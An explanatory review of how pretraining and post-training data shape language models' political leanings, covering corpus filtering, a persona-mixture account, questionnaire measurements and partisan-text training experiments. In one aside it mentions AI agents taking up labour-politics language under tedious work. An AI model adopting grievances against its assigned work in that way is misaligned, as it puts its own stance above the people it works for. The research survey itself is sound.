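# How training data shapes the political and economic views of language models, and why ideological content cannot simply be removed

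## How training text turns into stated opinions

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, what text comes next. Companies build chat assistants on such programs, the best known being OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. When people ask these assistants about taxes, strikes and immigration, the answers often favour a side. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of questionnaire audits, most of which put the models left of centre on economics and on the liberal side of social questions. These positions come mostly from the text used in training, rather than from anyone typing them in. The model first learns to predict from a huge collection of text, and a company then uses a much smaller set of examples to turn it into an assistant.

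### From corpus to assistant

Most of the corpus, the collection of documents a model is trained on, is web pages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers' corpora overlap with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that publishes monthly snapshots of part of the open web. The snapshots overrepresent wikis, news sites and blogs, and they skew heavily towards English. An active minority of users, disproportionately Western, educated and rich, writes most of what is on the web. Developers also add books. The programmer Simon Willison describes how Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books, having earlier downloaded pirated copies.

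Little public information exists about the training data of the newest commercial models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a total of more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and mentions Common Crawl, reference works, source code and text generated by earlier OpenAI models. EU law requires such summaries. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed 39 of them, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Outsiders therefore cannot count the political writing in a commercial corpus, and researchers who want to count it turn to open models.

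One of these is Olmo 3, a model family for which the Allen Institute for AI released the training data and every intermediate stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that its 5.9 trillion tokens are 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.9% computer code and only 0.04% Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks, with mathematics making up most of the rest. They don't list books separately. Encyclopedias matter more than their share suggests, because developers have often used Wikipedia as the standard for good writing when choosing which web pages to keep.

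These decisions are called data filtering, and they are made before training. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. They reduced these to 38.8 billion by using a blocklist of web addresses to remove spam and pornography, and by applying rules about length, repetition and language. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, then divided these among 24 topics, including "Politics". The team trained many tiny models on different blends of topics and used the blends that did best on test tasks to choose a final mixture, in which science and software have a much larger share than they have on the web. They included the best documents up to seven times, a practice known as upsampling.

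Each step in this process changes whose writing the model learns from, and how often, even though nobody set out to change the politics of the corpus. Ziems and colleagues cite work showing that quality filters built from Wikipedia and similar pages favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

Pretraining comes next and is by far the largest stage. The program takes in a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After trillions of repetitions, the result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers can also resume this training on an existing model with an added set of documents, which is called continued pretraining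 and costs far less than starting over.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of answers in which one was better than the other, and finally went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for answers that passed a check. Pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about 9. When people judge which answer in a pair is better, those judgments can come from few people. Ziems and colleagues mention a Peking University data set that rests on 28 hired annotators. They also mention OpenAssistant, a volunteer project whose annotators were 89.1% male.

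### Many writers in one model

In a forum thread about a rail strike, the next comment might come from a driver on the picket line or from a commuter who has just missed a job interview. The rest of the comment is much easier to predict if a model can infer from the first few words which of the two is writing. A model that has learned how each kind of writer argues, and which cues identify each, therefore predicts better than one that averages them together. Pretraining rewards this learning even though nobody specified it as a goal.

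*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who can write many characters, or personas. In this account, post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, present the idea as an old one that they are naming and testing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona more narrowly, as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because their values stay the same.

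The idea has a compact mathematical form. Sort the writers of the corpus into types and number the types k. Then:

P(text | prompt) = Σₖ P(k | prompt) × P(text | k, prompt)

The left side of the formula is the probability that the model produces a given text after a given prompt. The right side is a sum over types of writer. Each term multiplies the weight of type k, given the prompt, by the probability that a writer of that type would continue the prompt with that text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) states a continuous version of the formula and applies it to base models. *R²A* (2026) calls the first factor persona selection and the second persona realization. It cautions that this split describes the model's behaviour, and that the model need not contain a separate part for each.

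By Bayes' rule, the weight of type k given a prompt, P(k | prompt), is proportional to P(k) × P(prompt | k). P(k) is the type's weight before any prompt, which for an ideal base model is that type's share of the corpus.

An example with invented numbers shows what this implies for anyone who wants to remove text. Suppose that union organisers write 5% of a corpus and everyone else writes 95%. The prompt contains a passage about pointless, repeated work. (It is not a far-fetched prompt: in one experiment AI agents took up the language of labour politics under tedious work.) An organiser has a 0.30 chance of producing such a passage and any other writer 0.02, so organisers are 15 times likelier to do so. Their weight after the prompt is:

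(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.015 / 0.034 ≈ 44%

One passage in the prompt raises the weight of the organisers' documents in the prediction from a twentieth, their share of the corpus, to nearly half. Deleting half of those documents and nothing else lowers that weight to 28%, well over half of what it was. Deleting 90% lowers it to 7%, still more than the organisers' weight in the full corpus before any prompt. The last column below assumes that the prompt holds two such passages and that each counts as fresh evidence, so the factor of 15 applies twice.

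| Organisers' text deleted | Weight before the prompt | After one passage | After two passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 44% | 92% |
| Half | 2.6% | 28% | 86% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 7% | 54% |

So removing nine tenths of the organisers from the corpus still leaves them with more weight after two passages than they had after one passage with the full corpus.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested how far a real model behaves like this. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model from Meta, up to 128 example answers in the manner of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit the persona. As the number of examples increased, this probability rose slowly, then abruptly, then levelled off. A fitted Bayesian formula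 predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. To fit the data, the formula had to let evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, so the last column of the table probably overstates the effect of a second passage.

The link to the corpus is less certain. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to the model's answers, not to counts of training documents, so their result supports the claim about updating but doesn't show whether a type's starting weight equals its share of the text. Support for that step comes mainly from Kang and colleagues' theoretical argument that pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the corpus, and that the two would match in the ideal case of unlimited, representative data and complete training.

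### How post-training shifts the weights

The worked example describes a base model, but few people talk to base models, and developers want an assistant with one consistent voice. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training therefore makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the prompt. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations. For the base models, human replies were about as predictable as the models' own output. For the post-trained versions, the models' own output was very predictable and human replies were much less so, as one would expect if most of the weight had moved to a single speaker.

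Marks and colleagues give the prompt a larger role. In their formal statement of *the persona selection model*, each post-training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, and the result is still a distribution over possible Assistants, which the conversation can shift further. A measurement in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) fits this version better. Researchers took text that a model had written in some role and measured each token's surprisal (how improbable it was) when the same model was instructed only to be a helpful assistant. Surprisal started high and fell over the next several dozen tokens towards its level under the role instruction. The assistant persona therefore seems to start with a high probability, which falls as the model processes more text in another voice.

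Training on narrow examples can also change the persona broadly. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic bird names, which then began to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. In their explanation, training favours the kind of character who would have written the examples, and that character has other traits too. If that is right, a model's political lean could shift during post-training even if the data contained no political documents.

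The views that post-training can draw on still depend on the pretraining corpus. Minder and colleagues tested this by training models of 3 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) on 500 billion tokens. They inserted a short first-person reflection, written to fit a fixed statement of values, into about a tenth of the documents. All versions then went through the same post-training. Models trained with the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. Models given the reflections only in the last phase of pretraining ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models trained without them. The benefits shrank when the post-training examples did not match the inserted persona. The models were small, and the study tested moral values rather than party positions, but the result is evidence against the idea that post-training simply overwrites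 what came before.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona account explains, and one of their own tests fits it poorly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, even though it was completing the user's words and not the Assistant's. Over many variants of the test, the base model typically split almost evenly between the two. Post-training had evidently changed more than which character the model plays, since it also changed the model's predictions of what a user would report.

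### Knowing an ideology, voicing it on request, voicing it by default

Saying that a model "has absorbed socialism" conflates three things. A model knows an ideology if it can accurately state what adherents believe and why. It can voice the ideology if it can write as an adherent would when asked. It voices the ideology by default if it writes that way without being asked.

In the formula, a model's ability to voice socialism depends on P(text | k, prompt), or how well it has learned to write as a socialist. Whether it does so by default depends on P(k | prompt), the weight it gives socialists after an ordinary question. Knowledge of socialism depends less on any one type of writer. A historian or a hostile columnist can supply the facts, so a model trained on no socialist authors could still explain the labour theory of value correctly.

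In practice, the views a model can express range far beyond those it expresses by default. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) builds this difference into the definition of its task, since a persona can score low under the ordinary assistant prompt and high once the prompt requests it. Bućan and colleagues gave 70 political statements to seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first with no persona and then with 12 ideological descriptions for the model to adopt. Across 63,700 responses, the description accounted for about 88% of the variation on economics and 93% on social questions, while the identity of the model accounted for less than 3%. The large shares partly reflect the team's choice of descriptions that span the spectrum. That choice does not explain the small share for model identity, which would have been larger if a model had been unwilling to adopt some of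 the descriptions. Refusals stayed at 1.19% even when the prompt expressly allowed them.

Choosing "strongly agree" in character is a weak test of whether a model can write in a political voice, since a model might pick an anarchist's answers but be unable to write an anarchist's pamphlet. The result also depends on how much the prompt reveals about the persona's positions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) accounts for this by varying the instruction from a bare label to a description of several sentences. It compares each model without a persona to the same model under five political personas. A model given only a label has to draw the positions from its training, while a long description supplies them.

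It is also not always clear what counts as "by default". In the worked example, a prompt about pointless work shifts the weights much as a request for a persona would, even though it doesn't include one.

### Measuring a view

A model has a stance on a policy if it consistently supports or opposes it, and the overall direction of a set of stances is a lean. The same test can measure a model's default stances if the prompt names no persona, or its ability to voice a position if the prompt names one. Measuring what a model knows requires questions with right answers.

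The most common method is to give a model set statements and ask whether it agrees. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, take 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They put each statement in six forms, including a negation and a reversal, under 12 different instructions, and draw 30 answers to each combination, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. A score near 1 or −1 means that the model takes the same side almost every time, and a score near 0 means that it often switches sides. The repetition tests whether the answers stay consistent when the phrasing changes. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites work that found surveys unusable on base models because the answers varied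 too much with the phrasing. Even a stable lean on a questionnaire may not carry over to real referenda, as Barmettler (2026) found in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*.

Other studies let the model answer freely and have a person or a classifier score the answer for its stance. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both rating scales and free answers. Scales give numbers that are easy to compare but may reflect a tendency to agree rather than an opinion, while free answers are closer to how people use an assistant. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) infers a model's opinions from conversations of several turns, because real users argue back and press for a definite answer. With open answers, the result depends on the scorer, whose own bias can affect the score.

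Paired comparison measures whether a model treats two political sides alike. The tester sends two requests that differ only in political direction, such as one for an essay supporting a higher minimum wage and one for an essay opposing it, then compares the answers for quality and willingness to help. Anthropic's evenhandedness test, which Bućan and colleagues mention, compares answers to paired prompts. A model that wrote both essays equally well would do well on this test, regardless of how it answered a political questionnaire.

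Human readers can judge a model's political slant in place of a classifier. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) describes a Stanford study in which more than 10,000 Republicans and Democrats assessed 24 models and perceived every one as leaning liberal. Such judgements can also mislead, because some partisans answer these questions to send a message rather than to report what they saw.

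## Political text in open training corpora and how closely models follow it

If a model's default views reflect the mix of writers in its corpus, the political balance of the corpus should predict the model's answers. Testing this requires measuring both the documents and the model, so researchers need models with open training data. Ceron and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, on six data sets. Four belong to Olmo 3: its main pretraining corpus, Dolma 3; a smaller, more selective corpus for the last phase of pretraining, Dolmino 3; and two post-training sets, one of example answers and one of answer pairs. The other two are RefinedWeb, a web corpus used to train the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi, and the Pile, an older mixture of web pages, books, papers and code that the research group EleutherAI used to train its Pythia models.

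### Counting the documents

The team's classifier needed about 24 hours on one processor for every 100,000 documents. At that speed, the 9.7 billion web documents left for Olmo 3 after deduplication would take about 265 years, so the team drew random samples. For Olmo 2, the previous generation of the model, which they analysed in parallel, the sample from the main corpus had 299,915 documents.

Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B, labelled each document left, right or neutral according to its wording, the positions it took and what it emphasised or left out. If one model chose neutral and the other chose left or right, the document got the left or right label. If one chose left and the other chose right, it got Gemma's label.

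About 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents leaned left or right. At the pretraining rate, 9.7 billion documents would include more than 500 million political ones. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six data sets, by ratios of 1.66 to one up to 6.3 to one. The ratio can change considerably between generations of data, and in Olmo 2's example answers it was nearly 12 to one, though only 242 of those documents leaned right.

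The two sides also differ in what they write about. The team grouped the political documents by topic and listed the 20 most common topics for each side. In Dolma 3, the lists shared 16 topics, including elections, climate change, and one that combined workers, discrimination and federal law. The other topics on the left-leaning list included gender equality, race and the media, and affordable housing, while those on the right-leaning list included Christianity, tax bills in Congress, and a topic about markets, prices and profit.

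### Comparing documents with answers

A left-to-right ratio is too coarse to compare with a model's answers, so Ceron and colleagues also scored the training text and the answers on eight policy issues. The left favours four of them: a larger welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society (civil rights and minority protections) and an open foreign policy. The right favours the other four: liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation and privatisation), restrictive financial policy (budget cuts and debt reduction), law and order, and restrictive migration policy.

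A corpus's score on an issue is (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. The model's score starts from the 239 voting-advice statements, each of which the model answered 2,160 times. For one statement the result is r = (A − D) / (A + D), with A the number of agreements and D the number of disagreements. The team then combined the statements that bear on an issue:

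Stance = Σ |r| × (a × r) / Σ |r|

Here a is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. The |r| terms give consistent answers more weight. Suppose two statements both favour welfare, and a model scores 0.9 on one and −0.1 on the other. A plain average would be 0.4. The weighted score is (0.81 − 0.01) / 1.0 = 0.8, because the second answer was nearly random and gets little weight.

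The document counts that the team published give these scores for four of the corpora:

| Policy | The Pile | RefinedWeb | Olmo 2 main corpus | Olmo 2 answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger welfare state | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Environmental protection | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Liberal society | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Liberal economic policy | −0.47 | −0.49 | −0.52 | −0.55 |
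| Restrictive financial policy | −0.47 | −0.41 | −0.56 | −0.78 |
| Law and order | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.17 | −0.36 |

The corpora clearly lean left on economics. In the Pile, documents in favour of a larger welfare state outnumber those against by about two to one, and documents against liberal economic policy outnumber those in favour by almost three to one. The Olmo models' answers lean the same way on both. Across the pairs of models and corpora, the average correlation between the model's scores and the corpus's scores was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The exception was Pythia, whose correlation with the Pile was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

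### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Each of these correlations is calculated from only eight data points, so it has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The 95% confidence interval around 0.88 runs from roughly 0.46 to 0.98. The interval around Pythia's 0.66 runs from just below zero to 0.93, so Pythia may follow its corpus as closely as the other models do, or hardly at all.

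A larger problem is that left-leaning answers are coded as positive on the first four policies in the table and negative on the last four. A model that leaned left equally on every issue, regardless of how strongly its corpus favoured each, might score 0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the last four. Those scores would have a correlation of 0.90 with the Pile's, 0.91 with RefinedWeb's and 0.93 with the Olmo 2 main corpus's. A correlation of 0.88 is therefore what one would expect if corpus and model merely shared a general lean. It is good evidence that they fall on the same side, but very little evidence that the model follows the corpus issue by issue. A stricter test would be to reverse the signs of the last four policies, so that a higher score always meant further left, and then check whether the model leans furthest left on the same issues as the corpus.

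The study also cannot show whether a model follows its own corpus in particular. The four pretraining corpora are so similar, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.997, that a model that matches one will match them all. None of the six leans right. Without a contrasting case, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the documents from anything else these models have in common, and Ceron and colleagues say that it does not establish cause.

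### How far to trust the labels

Since language models did the classifying, their own lean could have produced the imbalance. To check for this, the team tested the classifiers on US news articles that human experts had labelled. On these, Qwen had a precision of 0.86 for the left and 0.81 for the right, which means that 86% of the articles it labelled left-leaning really were. Its recall, the share of each side's articles that it found, was only 0.51 for the left and 0.73 for the right. Gemma's figures were similar. Both models missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so on text of this kind the count would understate the left's lead. (The same low recall matters for anyone who wants to use such a classifier as a filter.)

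False positives are harder to assess. Qwen labelled about a tenth of the neutral news articles as partisan. The rate on ordinary web pages must be lower, since only 5.4% of pretraining documents received a partisan label. But three fifths of the test articles were partisan, compared with perhaps one in twenty web documents, and precision falls when the category is rare, so an unknown share of the 5.4% is mislabelled.

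Changing the stance classifier has already reversed one result. An earlier version of the study used a Llama model as the classifier and found that Olmo 2's pretraining data leaned against an open foreign policy. In the latest version, 859 documents from the model's main corpus support that policy and 534 oppose it. Chatterjee (2026) compared labels from language models with human labels and found that the models were fairly reliable on whether a partisan effect exists and on its direction, but tended to exaggerate its size. This suggests that the direction of the lean is more reliable than any particular ratio.

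Ceron and colleagues offer a check based on human labels instead. They searched the web corpora for the addresses of 94 news outlets whose articles experts had rated. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6% of the matching documents in Dolma 3 and 85.9% in RefinedWeb, but 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) lean left. In the earlier version of the study, correcting for this imbalance reduced the left-leaning share to between 59% and 65%.

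The "neutral" label covers centrist editorials and even-handed articles on tariffs as well as recipes. In a sample of 30,000 neutral documents, the team found 658, about 2%, whose main topic was government and elections, so a good deal of political writing falls outside the count. The classifiers' instructions also define left and right in American terms, as "Democratic/progressive viewpoints" and "Republican/conservative viewpoints", and give "death tax" and "corporate welfare" as telltale phrases. An anarchist pamphlet against the state and a Catholic encyclical on wages fit neither label well. The ratios describe the balance of US-style partisanship in English text, and would be little help in describing a corpus full of, for instance, Chinese state media.

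The other half of the comparison is weaker because base models are known to answer survey questions inconsistently. The weighted formula discounts contradictions, which makes these models look more decided than they are. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon) avoids questions altogether. It measures how well ten models predict the texts of different parties, on the reasoning that an unbiased model should predict them all equally well. For each model, it ranks five families of parties by how well the model predicts their manifestos, averaged over ten languages. Scores run from 0 for the worst predicted to 4 for the best, and equal treatment would give 2. Social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalists between 0.4 and 0.8. Base models and their post-trained versions gave nearly the same results.

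This supports the view that the pattern comes from pretraining, whatever later training adds to it. The pattern fits a simple left-to-right scale less well, because conservatives came second, with scores between 2.4 and 3.1, ahead of both liberals and the parties to the left of the social democrats. In Portugal, the radical-left Bloco de Esquerda and the far-right Chega were both among the hardest parties to predict. The models best predict the language of large, established parties, but predicting a party's language well is different from agreeing with the party.

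### Supreme Court cases and the C4 corpus

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared models' views on 32 US Supreme Court cases with human survey answers and with text in open training corpora. The cases covered matters such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An existing survey had asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each decision, and the team put the same questions to eight models, 30 times per case. They then searched five open corpora for documents containing keywords from each case, and had Llama-3-70B rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5.

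Only two of the models, both early versions of Olmo, had demonstrably been trained on one of the corpora in the form the team searched, the original Dolma. Their answers correlated with that corpus at 0.63 and 0.57. At 0.63, the corpus scores account for about 40% of the variation in the model's answers, so the relationship is real but weaker than the 0.88 over eight issues suggests. Neither model's answers correlated significantly with public opinion.

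The comparison with people helps with the coding problem. Both Olmo models and OpenAI's GPT-4o matched Dolma and two similar corpora significantly more closely than they matched any group of people. A general lean to the left would not explain this alone, because the models should then match Democratic respondents about as well as they match the corpora. Something more specific seems to connect these models to web text. However, OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4o was trained on, so a close match with Dolma does not show that a model learned from it.

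Several results do not fit this pattern. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with public opinion. BLOOMZ, which was trained on text in many languages, did not correlate significantly with the English corpora. Llama-3-70B matched Democrats nearly as well as it matched its presumed corpus, and the difference could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues also found no significant link with Olmo's post-training data, but that test was weak because one of the two datasets had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the other for only 10.

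Llama-3-70B scored the documents and other language models answered the questions, so the two may agree partly because language models process political text in similar ways. On 60 documents that a person also rated, the rank correlation between the person's ratings and Llama's was 0.68. That agreement is high enough for Llama's scores to be informative, but similar processing could still explain part of the match between the scores and the models' answers.

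*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines C4, a cleaned-up web corpus that Google used for several of its earlier models. The researchers chose 15 political topics and, according to the notes to their code, *Political Bias Detection in Language Models*, used a list of keywords to collect documents on each. ChatGPT and Claude then rated the documents while role-playing readers with different political views. The researchers found that the corpus leaned strongly progressive on social questions such as abortion, gender equality and gay rights, but was relatively balanced on economics.

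That is at odds with the steep opposition to liberal economic policy in the table above. The conflict is clearer in a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, which describes C4 as leaning right on the free market and favouring it. The cause is more likely to be a difference in what counts as a stance than a difference between the corpora, since open web corpora have proved to be so alike. A complaint about a drug company's prices might register as opposition to "free markets, deregulation, privatization" but not appear in a keyword search for documents about the free market.

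Ratings of economic text are also unusually uncertain. In an example that OwnYourAI reproduces, four simulated readers rated a tax reform editorial's support for higher taxes on a scale from −1 to 1, and gave it −0.8, −0.8, 0.0 and 0.5. When two people labelled documents for an earlier version of Ceron and colleagues' study, they agreed least on liberal economic policy, with an agreement score of 0.39 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and most on migration, with 0.81. The claim that training corpora lean left is therefore well supported on social questions but unsettled on economic ones.

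The link between C4 and models' answers is correspondingly modest. OwnYourAI reports a correlation across the 15 topics of 0.56 for a small Llama model and 0.40 for a small Gemma model, though the Gemma result is not statistically significant. C4 is at best a proxy for the two models' training data.

### Publishers that block crawlers

The mix of political text also depends on which sites allow crawlers. A publisher can ask AI companies not to crawl its site, or block their crawlers, and its articles then drop out of later snapshots of the web. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examines these restrictions by type of website, using categories from the internet company Cloudflare that separate news and politics from forums, business and entertainment.

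If news outlets block crawlers and blogs do not, a corpus loses proportionally more left-leaning text than right-leaning text, but the effect on its political balance is small. In Olmo 2's main corpus, Ceron and colleagues traced 11% of left-leaning documents and 7% of right-leaning ones to prominent news outlets. Blogs supplied 12% of the left-leaning documents and 17% of the right-leaning ones. Removing every document from the news outlets would lower the left-to-right ratio in that corpus from 2.75 to about 2.64. In the more selective corpus for the last phase of pretraining, where the outlets supplied 14% of left-leaning text and only 1% of right-leaning text, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to 2.7. Blocking would change the style and reliability of the political text more than its direction, since the corpus would contain less reported news relative to personal commentary.

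### Theory, labour history and economic doctrine

All these counts concern partisanship or policy. None counts political theory, labour history or economic doctrine separately, and nobody appears to have published a count that does. The closest material in the Supreme Court study is the 282 documents that Xu and colleagues retrieved from Dolma for a single case about union organisers' access to private property.

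The categories that developers use make such a count difficult. *Organize the Web* (2025), which sorts web pages by topic for pretraining, puts campaigns, legislation, geopolitics, protests and activism under a single politics heading. A history of the eight-hour day and a candidate's leaflet could both fall under it. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a collection of 242 billion tokens from Harvard's library, starts from older catalogue subjects that name socialism, communism and anarchism, but merges them with statistics, commerce and criminology into "social sciences".

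A finer count is possible because *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 24 trillion tokens of web text with three-digit subject codes modelled on the Dewey Decimal system. In Dewey, 331 is labour economics and 335 is socialism and related systems, so anyone could count the documents under each. Those who reuse such codes may discard this detail. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026), for example, combines everything from 330 to 339 into "economics", a category that includes both Marxism and banking.

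Even with a careful count by subject, a researcher would need stance labels to estimate how much socialist writing a model has learned to imitate. Code 335 covers the *Communist Manifesto*, a neutral textbook chapter about it and a polemic against it, and only the *Manifesto* gives a model practice in writing as a communist. However, the stance labels are least reliable on economics.

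## Experiments that add partisan text to training

Every corpus that Ceron and colleagues counted leaned left, so they had no right-leaning corpus for comparison. In experiments, researchers create that comparison by copying a trained model, continuing to pretrain one copy on left-leaning text and another on right-leaning text, and asking both the same questions. Because the copies start out identical and are trained the same way, any difference in their answers must come from the added text or from chance variation in training.

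*Rewriting History* (2025) defines the causal effect of training data as the measurable change in a model's behaviour after a controlled change to the data. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) suggests using such controlled changes to study history. To learn how a group of writers affected opinions about marriage, researchers could train one model with the group's works and another without them, then compare the two.

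Left-leaning and right-leaning text differ in topic and tone as well as politics, and this method cannot separate the effects of these differences. Comparing a single trained copy with the original model is riskier still, because it requires knowing what effect neutral text would have had. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 answers about economics that they had written to be balanced, and the model still moved to the right.

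### Six corpora and two small models

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that later work builds on, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They assembled left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning corpora from both news outlets and the discussion site Reddit, making six corpora of about the same size. The news came from a collection built for *POLITICS* (2022), which covers 11 US outlets from 2000 to 2021. The centrist Reddit corpus came from forums that are not about politics. They also removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful, to avoid creating hateful models.

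They continued pretraining two models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus. Both date from 2019 and are tiny by current standards. The largest RoBERTa has about 355 million parameters, and the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. Neither is a chat assistant, and RoBERTa was trained only to fill in missing words.

The team measured each model's political lean with the political compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed." The test gives an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). RoBERTa filled the gap in "I ... with this statement", and the team compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "support" with those of words like "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and a separate program classified the response as agreeing or disagreeing.

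Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small. RoBERTa's scores changed by an average of 1.60 points on social issues and 0.90 on economics after training on Reddit text, and by 0.64 and 0.61 after training on news.

Shifts in opposite directions have probably cancelled out in the published average for the Reddit corpora, because a six-point change from one of the three would by itself make the average size of the change 2.0. Feng and colleagues conclude that news affects a model's economic views more than social media does, although their own averages show a larger effect from social media.

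Feng and colleagues then tried to make RoBERTa more extreme by using more partisan text and repeating it more often, but this did not work. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score moved but stayed far from 10 or −10. They also split each corpus at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and most models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre than those trained on the earlier text. On economics, however, later posts from right-leaning Reddit forums left RoBERTa further to the left than earlier ones did. The team suspects that anti-establishment feeling in those forums was the cause. If so, a corpus's partisan label can be a poor guide to the economic views a model learns from it.

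There is some evidence that the views a model picks up in this way resemble those of a real audience. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) adapted models to online news, television or radio. The models' answers helped predict how the audiences of those media answered US surveys about COVID-19 and consumer confidence, and the predictions were better for people who followed the media closely.

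### Errors in detecting hate speech and misinformation

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a political lean affects tasks other than answering political questionnaires. They trained the original RoBERTa and its four left-leaning and right-leaning versions on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech or misinformation. On one of two hate speech data sets, the partisan versions' overall accuracy ranged only from 88.3% to 88.8%. On misinformation, it ranged from 86.0% for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text to 88.6% for the one trained on left-leaning news. The original model scored 88.8% on misinformation.

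The versions differed more in whom their errors affected. This table gives their scores on hate speech against four groups:

| Text added to RoBERTa | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

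The left-leaning versions scored one or two points higher at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues report that the right-leaning versions did better on hate speech against white people and men, but the table only partly supports this. The two news versions scored almost the same on hate speech against white people, and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text did worst of all on hate speech against men.

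When detecting misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with left-leaning media, while the right-leaning versions showed the opposite pattern. For example, both right-leaning versions classified as true an article labelled as false about Trump's claim that crime was reaching record levels, and both left-leaning versions classified it as false. Another article labelled as false covered Bernie Sanders's comments on water prices in Flint. Both left-leaning versions classified it as true, and both right-leaning versions classified it as false.

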